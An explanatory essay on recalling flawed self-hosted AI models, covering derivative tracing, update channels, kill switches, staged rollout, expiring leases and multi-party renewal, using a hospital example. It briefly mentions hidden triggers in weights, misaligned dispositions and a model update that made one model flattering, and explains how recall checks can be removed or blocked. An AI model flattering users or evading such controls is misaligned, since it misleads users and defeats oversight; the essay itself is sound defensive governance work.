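A developer that knows about a flaw still has to find the models that inherited it, and documentation is a poor guide. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) cites a finding that over 60% of the models on Hugging Face name no parent. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, 2026) studied 317,133 models and found that more than half didn't state how they were derived. Inferring the missing information from configuration files and tags raised the number of traceable chains from 31,795 to 131,788. Some of those inferences will be wrong, but knowing how a model was derived is useful because a compressed copy probably has the original's flaw, while a blend of several models may not.

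The weights provide better evidence. Further training usually changes a model only slightly, so a derivative remains measurably close to its parent. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool compares small samples of the weights, so it can check a 15-gigabyte model by downloading 100 to 300 megabytes. In a test, it identified the correct parent for all 13 derivatives and raised no false alarms among 107 unrelated pairs. It can also estimate how much each parent contributed to a blend. But it can't detect when somebody has trained a model from scratch on another model's outputs, and such a model might also have copied the flaw.

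If the weights are hidden inside a product, an investigator can only test the model by asking it questions. *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) uses multiple-choice questions that the original model consistently gets wrong in an unusual way. A derivative tends to choose the same wrong answers. The method identified 87.8% of related pairs and wrongly flagged 1% of unrelated ones when nobody was trying to evade it.

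Even a 1% false-positive rate matters when few products contain the faulty model. If 100 of 10,000 products do, the ancestry test would find about 88 of them and wrongly flag 99 others. These results would be a weak basis for ordering anyone to shut down, but good enough for sending a notice with a test for the fault. Ancestry shows only that a copy might be affected, because later training may have removed the flaw, hidden it or made it worse.

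### Patch, replace or shut down

The right response depends on whether anyone can confirm a repair and whether a clean alternative exists.

| Response | When it fits | Examples from the hospital network |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | The flaw appears on demand, and tests on fresh cases show that it has gone without serious new damage | Missing allergies; a hidden trigger that somebody has identified |
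| Replace | Nobody can confirm a repair, but a suitable model without the flaw is available | A suspected trigger that nobody can find; a misaligned disposition absent from another developer's model |
| Shut down | No confirmed repair or clean replacement is ready, and continued use would do more harm than stopping | A misaligned disposition in copies that can change prescriptions, while the network has no other model ready |

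Different operators may need to respond differently to the same flaw. The hospital's technicians can test an allergy patch on their retrained model, while a clinic that bought a modified copy from a supplier that has since disappeared may have to replace it. An operator's response can also change over time. A hospital might switch its copies off on the day of the warning, start using a different model two weeks later, and return to the original only if somebody finds the cause and outside testers cannot reproduce the behaviour.

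## Whether the correction channel becomes the shared point of failure

Any system that can install a developer's repair on every copy can also install a bad file on every copy. The imaginary hospital network keeps 40 local servers so that trouble at a supplier can't stop its work. If all 40 automatically install whatever the developer sends, one mistake or theft at the developer could disable them all at once. The GPT-4o update that made the model flattering also went out to all users, but OpenAI could reverse it on its own servers. Reversing a bad update on other people's machines can take much longer.

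### The CrowdStrike failure of July 2024

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs partly in the kernel, the core of the Windows operating system, where an error can crash the whole computer. Besides new versions of the program, the company sends out small configuration files that describe newly discovered attacks. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, it sent one that crashed the machines that loaded it. It replaced the file 78 minutes later, but Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the faulty file had by then affected about 8.5 million Windows devices. That was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many belonged to organisations that run critical services.

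CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a type of file that was defined with 21 inputs when the program supplied only 20. Earlier files accepted any value for the 21st input, so the program never looked it up. The new file required a specific value, so the program read past the end of its list and crashed Windows. CrowdStrike's automatic checker was also built for 21 inputs and passed the file. The company had stress-tested this type of file in March, and four earlier releases had worked, so it sent out the new file without repeating the test.

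The corrected file didn't help machines that crashed again on restart before they could download it. Someone had to start each of these in a recovery mode and delete the bad file, which on an encrypted disk could require a recovery key. As TechRadar's *Microsoft believes 8.5 million devices were affected by CrowdStrike update outage* explained, staff had to do this one computer at a time unless administrators could automate it. CrowdStrike introduced automated repairs on 22 July. According to its *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024), the number of CrowdStrike's Windows installations online was over 97% of its pre-update level by 24 July and about 99% by 29 July. Those figures include machines that never crashed, so the crashed machines recovered more slowly than the percentages suggest.

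Customers could already choose to stay one or two versions behind on the main program, but that setting did not apply to the configuration files. CrowdStrike's *Technical Details* (2024) notes that the company updates these files several times a day in response to new attacks. Delaying the updates by a week would therefore leave a customer exposed to those attacks. A model developer could easily make the same exception for a filter or a new system prompt, because such corrections are small and often urgent.

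A bad model update would probably be easier to remove, since weights don't run in the kernel and technicians could normally still log in to the server. It could also be much harder to notice, because a crashed computer is obvious, while a model that has started to leave out drug doses keeps producing summaries.

### The SolarWinds compromise

In 2020, attackers used SolarWinds' update channel to deliver their own code to customers of Orion, the company's program for monitoring computer networks. According to the US Government Accountability Office, Russia's foreign intelligence service had broken into SolarWinds as early as January 2019. It began adding malicious code to Orion in February 2020, and customers could download the altered updates from late March to early June. The code stayed dormant for about two weeks after installation, then collected information that helped the attackers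 decide which victims to pursue. A security firm found the first evidence in November.

Nearly 18,000 customers could have received an altered update. SolarWinds estimated that the attackers exploited fewer than 100 of those customers, and a US official said nine federal agencies were among the victims.

SolarWinds' *An Investigative Update of the Cyberattack* explains that the attackers altered the automated process that turns source code into a finished program, but not the stored source code itself. SolarWinds then signed the altered program as genuine. Requiring several people to sign would not have helped if they had all signed the same altered file. The company now builds its software in three separate environments and compares the results, so an attacker would have to compromise all three.

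A model developer could use that defence when compressing and packaging weights, because those steps can produce an identical file every time. It is harder to use for training, which is expensive to repeat and rarely produces exactly the same weights twice, so the developer would learn little from a mismatch.

Customers were safe if they never installed the altered update or installed it on a server without internet access. The hospital network could similarly block outgoing connections from its model servers without slowing them down. This would limit what a compromised program could send out, but it would not stop a hidden trigger in the weights from corrupting summaries.

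### Rightful owners with other aims

A channel can also cause harm while its rightful operators control it. In 2009 Amazon deleted copies of *1984* and *Animal Farm* from customers' Kindles after learning that the seller had no right to publish them. Amazon refunded the buyers and later apologised. In 2016 some HP printers began to reject other companies' ink cartridges because of an update HP had sent months before. HP then offered another update to remove the restriction.

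Remote control can also serve aims that most people would support. In 2022, after Russian troops took farm machinery from a John Deere dealer in occupied Ukraine, someone locked the machines remotely, and they would not start when they reached Chechnya. But the same system can also lock farmers out of tractors they own.

Cutting off an online service has much the same effect. In July 2025 Microsoft cut off Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the European Union imposed sanctions on it. Microsoft restored the service within days, after Nayara went to court. As with the suspension of Claude Fable 5, a government's decision affected customers through a company that might not have acted otherwise.

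If copies of a self-hosted model installed updates automatically, the owner of the update channel would have similar opportunities. The owner could add a paid feature to a security fix, or a government could order the owner to send one newspaper a model that refuses to discuss certain subjects. The HP case also suggests slower damage, because operators who lose a function to an update have reason to distrust the next one, even if it fixes a dangerous flaw.

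### The dispute over kill switches in AI chips

A kill switch disables a device remotely. Kill switches in AI chips could stop copies that no voluntary channel reaches, because even a criminal who ignores every notice needs chips to run them. So far, the public dispute over kill switches has been about chips smuggled into China.

In 2025 Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois, planned a law to verify where exported chips were. Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling* reported that Google already tracked the chips in its own data centres. PC Gamer's *One US politician wants to add trackers to Nvidia's GPUs* reported that the plan might also stop chips from starting up in restricted countries, although Foster vouched only for the tracking technology.

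Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, answered that August in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. It called a built-in switch "a gift to hackers and hostile actors", because anyone who learned to operate it could disable hospital scanners and air-traffic systems. It cited the Clipper Chip, a 1993 American encryption chip that gave the government a way to read messages. Researchers found serious flaws in the chip, and it made users less confident in the systems that contained it. Nvidia did not object to monitoring software or remote wiping that users control.

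Nvidia also had a commercial reason to reassure customers. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs* noted that Chinese regulators had summoned the company's executives the week before over suspected tracking in its H20 chips.

Supporters of chip controls mostly defend location checks, which report where a chip is without disabling it. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an American advocacy group, points to working prototypes on Nvidia's H100 chips. It argues that adding location would take little technical change because chips already report their temperature and power use. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Foster said in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him they could do it (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking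 Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Foster had nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment.

The resulting bill, the Chip Security Act, is milder than the argument about kill switches suggests. The committee text quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) would let the Commerce Department choose among methods that include location signals and periodic inspections. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the American think tank CSIS, describes a draft that forbids features that could disable a chip "without due process" and postpones stronger measures, such as slowing chips down, until after a study. That wording could still allow chips to be disabled through a lawful procedure. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on 3 December 2026 the last senator whose approval was needed agreed to attach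 the Act to the annual defence bill.

A voluntary tool can quickly become compulsory, as happened with Nvidia's monitoring service for data centres. Nvidia presented the service as optional in December 2025. On 30 November 2026 it announced that companies outside the United States that rent out AI chips would have to use it (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The service monitors chips and doesn't switch them off, but the change took less than a year and required no new hardware.

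For the hospital network, a kill switch in the chips would be worse than a forced update to the model. The network's second fallback may be a model from another developer, which a bad update to the first model would not affect. But if both models run on the same make of chip, one stolen key or mistaken order could stop them both. People who want a kill switch for dangerous AI are right that location checks leave a gap, since a check can find a copy but can't stop it. However, the switch would create a shared point of failure for every model on the hardware, including the ones that work properly.

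### Staged rollout

After the July failure, CrowdStrike began releasing its configuration files in stages. It now sends a file to a small group, collects data on the effects, and then either sends the file to a larger group or withdraws it.

Suppose a developer sends an update to 1% of its 100,000 copies on the first day, raises the total to 10% on the second, and sends it to the rest on the third. The damage from a bad update depends on how soon somebody notices the fault and stops the rollout.

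| Time until somebody notices | Copies with the bad update |
|---|---|
| 6 hours | 1,000 |
| 30 hours | 10,000 |
| 3 days | 100,000 |

If the fault shows within six hours, staging limits it to 1,000 copies instead of 100,000. But staging also delays an emergency fix by one day for 9,000 copies and by two days for 90,000, which adds up to an extra 189,000 copy-days of running with the old flaw.

Which of these matters more depends on the harm from each. Let one unit be the harm from one missing drug allergy, and suppose the update has a 1% chance of a serious fault that shows within six hours and would do 100 units of harm per copy. Staging then prevents 99,000 units of harm on average (1% × 99,000 copies × 100 units). In the other 99% of cases, it prolongs the old flaw by 189,000 copy-days. Staging is therefore better if the old flaw does less than about 0.53 units of harm per copy per day.

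The 40 copies in the hospital network together omit about ten allergies a day, or 0.25 per copy, so the developer should release that repair in stages. A fix for clumsy letters can wait even longer. But if attackers are already using a weakness and doing 5 units of harm per copy per day, a two-day delay is too long.

The developer can also shorten the stages. Six-hour intervals would still catch any fault that appears within six hours, but the last copies would be only 12 hours late, and the threshold would rise to about 2.1 units per copy per day. The interval should match how long the likely faults take to appear, because waiting a day wastes time when most of them appear sooner.

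Staging across all operators can also reveal rarer faults than a hospital's own trial can. If each copy writes 50 summaries a day, the first 1,000 copies write 12,500 in six hours. A fault that affects one summary in 5,000 has about a 92% chance of occurring in that time. On the hospital's first two servers, it would have a 2% chance of occurring in a whole day. Someone still has to notice the fault. The first group also needs to include hospitals, because a fault in medical summaries won't show up on copies that draft marketing emails.

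Releasing the update in stages would have done little against the SolarWinds attackers. A first stage of one per cent would have reached 180 of the 18,000 customers, and if the attackers had chosen their victims at random, they would have exploited about one of those 180. The code also lay dormant for two weeks, far longer than any reasonable stage for an urgent fix. Staging a security fix also lets attackers study the version given to the first group and use what they learn against everyone else. This would be harder with weights than with ordinary code, but attackers could compare how the old and new models answer the same questions.

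### The operator's right to delay or refuse

If operators decide when to install an update, neither a thief nor a government can use the channel to change every copy at once. This is the main reason a voluntary channel does not fully restore the shared point of failure that local copies remove. The protection works only if the operators' control covers everything the channel can deliver. Many CrowdStrike customers had a setting that let them delay program updates, but they were still hit by a configuration file because the setting did not cover it.

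The correction is delayed until the operator acts, which may never happen. The delay is worthwhile when the operator uses it to test the correction, and when the flaw mainly threatens people to whom the operator answers. If every operator waits for others to go first, nobody finds a fault in the correction any sooner. Developers could avoid this by offering support to operators who volunteer to go first.

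The hospital network has a particular reason to delay updates when its hosted service is down, because it is then relying on the local copies and a bad update would do the most harm. A sensible rule would be to update the local copies only while the hosted service is running, unless the flaw being fixed is more dangerous than an interruption. If the same company supplies both, the network should also avoid automatic updates to the local copies, since an attacker inside that company could disable both services on the same day.

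A health ministry that gives hospitals three days to install a critical fix has to allow for a staged rollout. A hospital that receives the fix on the third day has almost no time to test it. The ministry could count the three days from when the fix reaches each hospital, and require the hospital to stop or restrict the model until the fix arrives.

An operator that can veto a hijacked update can also veto a genuine one, which is a serious drawback when the update would fix a misaligned disposition that could hurt outsiders. Only a public authority that knows about the copy could overrule the veto.

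### Rollback without a network

The CrowdStrike recovery was slow largely because the crashed machines needed a new file and couldn't stay online to get it. The hospital network already keeps the old weights on disk, so it only needs a command that restores them without contacting anyone. That adds almost no delay to an update and could cut recovery from days to minutes.

The program that loads the model needs the same protection, because the old weights are useless if the loader crashes. Operators should avoid updating both on the same day. The technicians should also practise the rollback with the network cable unplugged, to check whether it depends on an outside login or licence check.

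The previous version still has the flaw that the update was supposed to fix. If that flaw is dangerous enough, the network should switch to its second fallback instead of rolling back.

### Separate channels for warnings and forced action

A warning can go to all 100,000 operators at once because it changes nothing on their machines. This removes much of the conflict between speed and caution. The developer can announce a dangerous flaw immediately, the hospital can stop its copies within 75 minutes, and the repaired weights can still arrive in stages over two days. The hospital then spends two days on the second fallback, which is justified if the flaw would do more harm than slower paperwork.

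A false warning could also do damage, since thousands of hospitals might switch off good models on the same afternoon. The warning channel therefore needs its own keys, and operators should confirm an urgent notice through a second source, such as the health ministry. Confirming by phone might add 15 minutes, which is reasonable for a copy that drafts hospital letters but too long for one that is actively damaging other systems.

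Any power to force a stop should be slower to use than the warning channel and should require approval from several organisations. Suppose three of five key holders must agree, and each has a 60% chance of answering within an hour. The chance of getting three answers in that hour is 68%. If each has a 90% chance of answering within four hours, the chance of getting three answers in that time is 99%. A delay of a few hours is worth accepting where operators can already stop their own copies, but it would be harder to justify for copies that could spread or do irreversible harm within an hour.

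Developers should keep commercial changes, such as new features and prices, out of both channels so that operators can accept a security fix without wondering what else they are agreeing to.

### Public logs of updates

A public log is a list that anyone can check an update against before installing it. Nobody can delete an entry unnoticed. Web browsers already rely on such logs for the certificates that identify websites. For models, each entry would contain the hash of the new file, the time, and the name of whoever approved it. The hospital's software would refuse any update that wasn't listed.

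This makes it hard to secretly send one target a different version. A government could still order a developer to give a newspaper altered weights, but the file would appear in the log, where outsiders could ask why only one customer had received it. Forced stops should appear in the log too.

The log would not have stopped the SolarWinds attack, because the altered updates were official releases and would have looked like any others. Recording an update takes seconds, so a developer should do it even in an emergency. Waiting a day for outsiders to examine the file makes sense when an update fixes no urgent flaw, but during an attack the developer can record the hash at once and publish the explanation after operators have had time to install the fix.

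## How long a copy should run without renewed permission

An operator that can refuse any update can also ignore a recall, or may never hear of it. Under a lease, a copy runs for a fixed period after its permission was last renewed, then stops or switches to a limited mode. The people who grant permission can recall the copy by not renewing it, so the recall doesn't depend on the operator receiving or obeying an order.

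Gray and Cheriton (1989), in *Leases*, proposed permission that expires unless renewed, for computers that keep local copies of shared files. In their design, a crash or a lost connection could slow the system down but couldn't make it use wrong data, and short leases kept the delays small. A hospital that relies on an AI model can't treat a lapsed lease as a mere delay. A short lease limits the harm from a faulty model, but it also stops a sound one sooner when renewals fail.

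### One number for two risks

In the imaginary hospital network, the lease lasts L days and the software renews it every day. If the provider grants the renewals and then disappears, the local copies run for L more days. They also run for L more days if the developer recalls the model and the notice never reaches the hospital. L is therefore both the longest loss of the provider that the fallback can survive and the longest time a faulty copy can run after a recall.

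In the earlier example, the model left out ten drug allergies a day. A 30-day lease would keep the model running throughout the network's two-week loss of the hosted service, but if a recall never arrived, the model would leave out about 300 more allergies before the lease expired. A three-day lease would reduce that to about 30, but it would expire 11 days before the service returned.

The hospital gets the full benefit of L only if it renews often. If it waits until the last day, the provider's trouble may begin when the lease has only hours left. With daily renewals, a six-day lease always has at least five days left. The software can warn technicians at the first missed renewal, which gives them about five days to prepare the second fallback.

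When its permission lapses, a copy could switch to a limited mode instead of stopping. The hospital's copies might go on drafting letters but stop summarising long records. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), a design study for AI chips, compares such a mode to a "bill of rights", because it guarantees some uses that nobody can withdraw. But nobody can reliably force owners to update the limited mode, so any loophole in it stays open. A limited mode suits a fault that affects one task. If the whole model may be misaligned, the mode reduces what the copy can do but leaves it running.

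### Why the web came to rely on expiry

Websites have long faced a similar choice. A website proves its identity to a browser with a certificate, a file signed by the company that issues it. If someone steals the site's secret key, the issuer can revoke the certificate. Browsers used to check with the issuer whether a certificate had been revoked when they connected to a site.

Browser makers had to decide what to do when a revocation check got no answer. Rejecting the certificate is called hard-fail, and accepting it is called soft-fail. ImperialViolet's *Revocation checking and Chrome's CRL* (2012), a blog post by a Chrome developer, explains why browsers chose soft-fail. Login pages for public Wi-Fi often block the certificate issuer's servers, and if those servers broke down, hard-fail would make many websites unreachable. But an attacker who can impersonate a website can often block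 the check too, so the post compares soft-fail to "a seat-belt that snaps when you crash". Chrome's developers planned to drop the online checks and send browsers a list of revoked certificates instead. An attacker could still block the list, but would have to keep blocking it from the day of the revocation.

Two years later ImperialViolet (2014) reported that everyone still used soft-fail. Certificate issuers and browser makers have since agreed, in CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025), to cut the maximum life of a certificate from 398 days to 47. Twenty-five issuers voted in favor, five abstained and none opposed, and Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla all supported the change. The limit fell to 200 days in March 2026 and will fall to 100 in March 2027 and 47 in March 2029, according to *SC081v3 and the 47‑Day Certificate Era* (2025). The ballot describes revocation services as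 unreliable, partly because several parties have to act before a revocation takes effect. A browser needs only a clock to enforce an expiry date. If revocation fails completely, a key stolen at a random moment remains useful for half the certificate's life on average, which is 199 days under the 398-day limit and about 24 under the 47-day limit.

If a self-hosted model checked online for a recall and stopped whenever it got no answer, an outage of the recall server would stop the model too. If it carried on regardless, anyone could defeat a recall by blocking the connection. A lease lets the copy run without an answer for L days (soft-fail) and stops it after that if it still has none (hard-fail). Petrie and colleagues likewise favour expiry for chips. They consider an expiring licence the only reliable remote off-switch, because the owner controls what information reaches a chip and can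 block a stop signal.

The comparison with website certificates has two weak points. A website can get its next certificate from any of dozens of issuers, whereas a leased model may depend on one company for renewal. A certificate's expiry is also enforced by the visitor's browser, which the website doesn't control. A self-hosted model runs on the operator's own machines, so the operator may be able to switch off the expiry check.

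### Software checks and locked weights

The simplest lease is a check in the program that loads the model. The program reads a small signed file with an expiry date and stops answering after that date. Anyone who controls the machine can delete the check or set the clock back, so it works only if the operator wants to keep it. The hospital network might well want to, because it never registered with the developer and could easily miss a warning about allergies. It would almost certainly notice if 40 copies stopped. A health ministry could also require the check and inspect it.

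If an operator might remove the check, the developer needs stronger protection, such as encrypting the weights and releasing the key only to approved hardware.

1. The hospital downloads the encrypted weights, which are useless without the key.
2. A protected area of the server's processor produces an attestation, a signed statement of the hardware and software it is running.
3. A key server checks the attestation and sends the key in a form that only this processor can read.
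4. The processor decrypts the weights inside the protected area and begins to answer requests.
5. When the lease ends, the protected software erases the key unless a new approval has arrived.

The fifth step makes permission to run the model expire unless it is renewed. *Amulet* (2025) describes much the same first four steps for users' own devices. A protected area of the device scrambles the weights before an ordinary graphics processor does the heavy computing, so the processor never holds them in readable form. *Tessera* (2026) encrypts the model's key so that only a secret fused into one device's chip can decrypt it, which means a copy of the file cannot be decrypted on another machine.

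*A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports on a specification from the company OPAQUE that also lets a developer withdraw access later. OPAQUE says it ran the exchange on an Nvidia H100 and on AMD and Intel servers. The public demonstration is weaker evidence because its 91 checks, which all pass, use made-up attestations and skip the verification of graphics processors. An attacker who has extracted the signing key from the hardware could also produce valid signatures, and researchers have documented physical attacks on such chips.

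These attacks matter more as the number of sites grows. If 1,000 sites hold a locked model and each has a 0.1% chance per year of somebody extracting the weights, the chance of at least one extraction in a year is 63%. After an extraction, the thief could run copies without permission, although the developer could still recall the hospitals' leased copies.

A lock also reduces the operator's independence. OPAQUE's platform chief, Imran Siddique, told Pogorelec's publication that the standard "protects the model from the customer". The hospital's technicians could no longer examine the weights, and could retrain them only in ways the developer had allowed.

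Some companies already put their best models on customers' premises. *AWS and Anthropic bring frontier AI to customers' on-premises environments* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that Claude models can now run in customers' own data centres, where neither AWS nor Anthropic can see the data. The Turkish bank Akbank uses them for customer support and risk management. Nvidia describes a similar on-premises preview of Google's Gemini models. But AWS deploys, operates and manages the machines that run Claude, so a model in a customer's own building may still depend on the supplier. A bank that wants a fallback should find out how long its copy would run if the supplier withdrew.

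### Licences for chips

Another proposal puts the lease on the chip instead of the model. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes a version that a chip maker could deliver by updating the chip's built-in software. A regulator signs a licence for one chip and a fixed number of clock cycles. The chip checks the signature, its own identity number and whether it has used the licence before, then counts down and halts at zero. The example licence allows 10^15 cycles, which would last a little under seven days at 1.7 billion cycles a second.

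If one of the hospital's chips loses power, it also loses the rest of its current licence, so a power cut during a provider's outage could disable the fallback unless the chip had another licence stored. But stored licences lengthen L. A hospital with four unused week-long licences could run a faulty model for four more weeks after a recall. And because the example licence counts cycles and has no calendar date, a spare server could start using one a year later. Petrie suggests that regulators ask for proof that a chip has used its licences before issuing more. For recalling models, putting a date in each licence would be simpler.

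Later proposals also use licences that expire. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025), a chip whose licence has run out shuts down or works at reduced capacity. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) treats the licence as a pause button for governments and warns that well-resourced owners may tamper with versions that rely on the chip's built-in software. Petrie and colleagues want a tamper-proof enclosure that wipes the chip's secrets when opened, and mention compulsory updates every three months as an example.

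These chip-licensing designs are mostly meant to control the training of dangerous models or the smuggling of chips. They are an imprecise way to recall a faulty model because an expired licence, like a kill switch, stops every model on the chip.

### Weights that are already public

None of these methods can enforce a lease on weights that anyone can already download unencrypted. Whoever runs the weights can leave out the software check and doesn't need a decryption key. Withholding a licence can stop a particular chip, but the same file will run on an older chip that doesn't need one. Petrie and colleagues concede that their system could feasibly govern only the frontier of AI, and that people will always find some unrestricted chips for small jobs. Running a model the size of gpt-oss-120b is a small job in this sense, because it needs only one graphics processor.

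Leases are therefore an option for future models that developers release in locked form, and for operators who accept a lease on an open model. A developer that insists on very short leases may lose customers to models without leases. Open models are at most about a year behind the best hosted ones, so a customer can refuse a lease without giving up much capability, and would then be running a copy that nobody can recall.

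### The best length for the hospital network

The choice of lease length, L, depends on how often outages and flaws occur and how much damage they do. Suppose the provider fails a times per year, and the length of a failure follows an exponential distribution with a mean of m days, so longer failures are rarer. Suppose also that each day without any model does c in damage. The lease covers the first L days of each failure, which leaves an average of m·e^(−L/m) days uncovered. Uncovered outages therefore do a·c·m·e^(−L/m) in damage per year.

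Flaws serious enough for a recall appear b times a year. Most copies stop as soon as the recall arrives, but a share q never receive it and run for L more days, at a cost of d a day. For a single hospital, q is the chance that the recall doesn't reach it. The total yearly cost is:

a·c·m·e^(−L/m) + b·d·q·L

Adding a day to the lease saves a·c·e^(−L/m) in outages and adds b·d·q in exposure to flaws. The best lease is the one at which these are equal:

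L = m × ln(a·c ÷ (b·d·q))

If the ratio in brackets is below one, the best L is zero, and the copy shouldn't run without live permission.

For the hospital network, suppose the provider fails twice a year, for an average of two days each time, and a serious flaw appears once every five years. A day without a model does 100 units of harm, a day with a faulty model does 500, and there is a 10% chance that the recall doesn't arrive. Then a·c is 200, b·d·q is 10, and L is 2 × ln 20, or about six days.

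| Lease | Yearly cost of outages | Yearly cost of running after a recall | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 400 | 0 | 400 |
| 1 day | 243 | 10 | 253 |
| 3 days | 89 | 30 | 119 |
| 6 days | 20 | 60 | 80 |
| 14 days | Less than 1 | 140 | 140 |
| 30 days | Almost 0 | 300 | 300 |

The hospital doesn't need precise figures, because any lease between four and nine days keeps the expected loss within a fifth of the minimum. Doubling the harm from a flaw shortens the best lease by only 1.4 days, because that harm enters the formula through a logarithm. The average outage matters more, since doubling it doubles the best lease.

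If a flaw were 20 times as harmful, at 10,000 a day, the best lease would fall to zero. A misaligned disposition in copies that control important equipment could plausibly do that much harm. More reliable recall notices make the best lease longer. If only 1% of recalls failed to arrive, it would be almost 11 days, so an operator with a reliable warning channel can safely give copies more independence.

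### Losses that last for weeks

A six-day lease would have run out during an outage as long as the 19-day suspension of Claude Fable 5. If the hospital had lost its whole hosted service for those 19 days, and the same provider was responsible for renewing the lease, the hospital would have had neither the hosted model nor its own copy for the last 13 days. At 100 a day, those days add up to 1,300, about 16 times the yearly total in the table.

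The exponential assumption fails for long outages because they have different causes from short ones. Engineers usually repair a technical fault within hours or days, but a sanctions dispute lasts until officials or a court settle it, and a bankrupt provider may never return. If outages followed an exponential distribution with an average length of two days, about one in 13,000 would last longer than 19 days. With two outages a year, the hospital would wait more than 6,000 years for one that long. An outage that has lasted ten days probably isn't a technical fault, so the hospital should expect a much longer wait than the average of two more days implied by an exponential distribution.

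A better model adds a second kind of loss that is rare and lasts 30 days on average. The best lease length then depends heavily on how often this second kind occurs.

| Frequency of long losses | Best lease |
|---|---|
| Never | 6 days |
| Once in 20 years | 7 days |
| Once in 10 years | 9 days |
| Once in 5 years | 21 days |

Hosted AI services haven't existed for long enough to show which row is right. Even when the frequency of long losses is known, the lease is a poor defence against them. With one long loss every 20 years and the best lease of seven days, those losses still account for about 119 of the hospital's average annual total, compared with 82 for everything else. A longer lease would cover more of them, but it would also let faulty copies run longer after every missed recall. And if the only provider that can renew the lease goes bankrupt, the copies will stop when it expires,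 however long it is.

### Permission from several organisations

The hospital can avoid most of this problem if someone other than the provider renews the lease. The provider's outage, bankruptcy or account closure then doesn't affect the permission, and the local copies can keep running however long the provider is unavailable.

A single outside renewer would be a new point of failure. Hupfeld, Kolbeck and colleagues (2008), in *FaTLease*, dealt with this in storage systems by having several computers agree on each lease, so that leasing could continue when some of them failed. Suppose any three of five organisations can together renew the hospital's lease. If each is unavailable 10% of the time, independently of the others, renewal fails only when at least three are unavailable at once, which happens 0.9% of the time, compared with 10% for a single renewer.

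The number of approvals also determines how many organisations must refuse before the copies stop.

| Approvals needed, out of five | Chance that a renewal fails | Refusals needed to stop the copies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001% | 5 |
| 2 | 0.05% | 4 |
| 3 | 0.9% | 3 |
| 4 | 8% | 2 |
| 5 | 41% | 1 |

Petrie and colleagues mention both ends of this range for governments. If a licence from any one government is enough, no other government can shut the chips down, but one careless government can keep dangerous chips running. If all or a majority must sign, each can hold the others to account. Petrie's earlier paper suggests requiring two-thirds of approved regulators, mainly to protect against a stolen key. For the hospital, requiring three of five renewers is a reasonable compromise, because no single renewer, whether lazy or hostile, can decide the outcome.

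Locked weights can use the same arrangement. *EigenAI* (2026), a design for running AI models verifiably, splits a decryption key among several servers. No server can rebuild the key alone, and each sends its share only to hardware that has passed attestation. If the hospital's renewers held such shares, each new lease would require enough of those shares, and the developer couldn't block a renewal by itself.

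Shared renewal also changes the best lease length, because the lease no longer has to outlast the provider's troubles, only failures that separate the hospital from most of its renewers, such as a cut cable. If such a failure happens once a year and lasts half a day on average, and the other figures stay the same, the formula gives a lease of about 1.2 days. The hospital's copies would keep running through a 19-day loss of its provider, and a faulty copy would stop within about a day of a recall, even if it never received the recall. But if three renewers refused for a bad reason, the hospital would also lose its copies in about a day. A lease closer to six days would give it more time to go to court or find another renewer.

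Sites without a network connection can't use such short leases. Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud* page advertises an offline version of the company's cloud that is "built to remain disconnected in perpetuity". A courier could bring the signed renewals, but a site with weekly deliveries would need a lease of at least two weeks to keep its copy running after a missed delivery. If a flawed copy would be too dangerous to leave running for two weeks, the site shouldn't depend on that model.

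### Who should renew the lease

Whoever renews permission needs enough expertise to judge a warning and should have little to gain from the decision. Petrie argues that chip makers shouldn't decide on licences, because they might approve too many to avoid bad publicity, though they could deliver licences that a regulator had approved. Model developers have a similar conflict of interest, since they may renew a flawed version to avoid an embarrassing recall, or refuse to renew a sound one to sell its successor. But they also know their models best, so they should vote on renewals without being able to veto them.

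For the hospital network, the five organisations might be its health ministry, an association of hospitals, a university laboratory, another country's AI safety institute and the developer. Renewal should be automatic unless an organisation objects, because otherwise three understaffed offices could stop a hospital's model by forgetting to sign. An objection should name the flaw.

The 0.9% figure assumes that the renewers fail independently, and they may not. If there is a 2% chance at any time that a single cause stops all five, the chance of failure rises to 2.8%. Most of that comes from the single cause, so adding more renewers of the same kind would barely help.

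Coercion is the most worrying shared cause. If three of the five are in one country, the government there can stop every copy at once by ordering all three to withhold approval, or force them to keep approving a model that the other two consider dangerous. No government should therefore have authority over more than two. In the hospital's case, the ministry and the association would already be under the same government, so the university and the developer should be abroad, in different countries.

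Organisations in different countries aren't necessarily independent. A European university that keeps its signing key on an American cloud service could lose access to the key under American sanctions, just as a judge at the International Criminal Court lost access to digital services. Five organisations with the same main funder could come under pressure together. If five organisations rely on the same laboratory for warnings, one false report might persuade them all to refuse renewal.

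Renewers, or whoever controls them, might also single out one operator. Petrie and colleagues discuss this problem for chips that must prove their location by contacting a trusted landmark. If the requests are anonymous, the landmark can't ignore a particular chip, although it could refuse all anonymous requests. Model leases can avoid the problem more simply if the renewers sign one statement that a particular version may run until a particular date, and publish it for everyone. A newspaper and a hospital could then download the same file, so nobody could withhold renewal from the newspaper's copies without also stopping the hospital's. However, renewers also couldn't cut off a single operator that was misusing the model.

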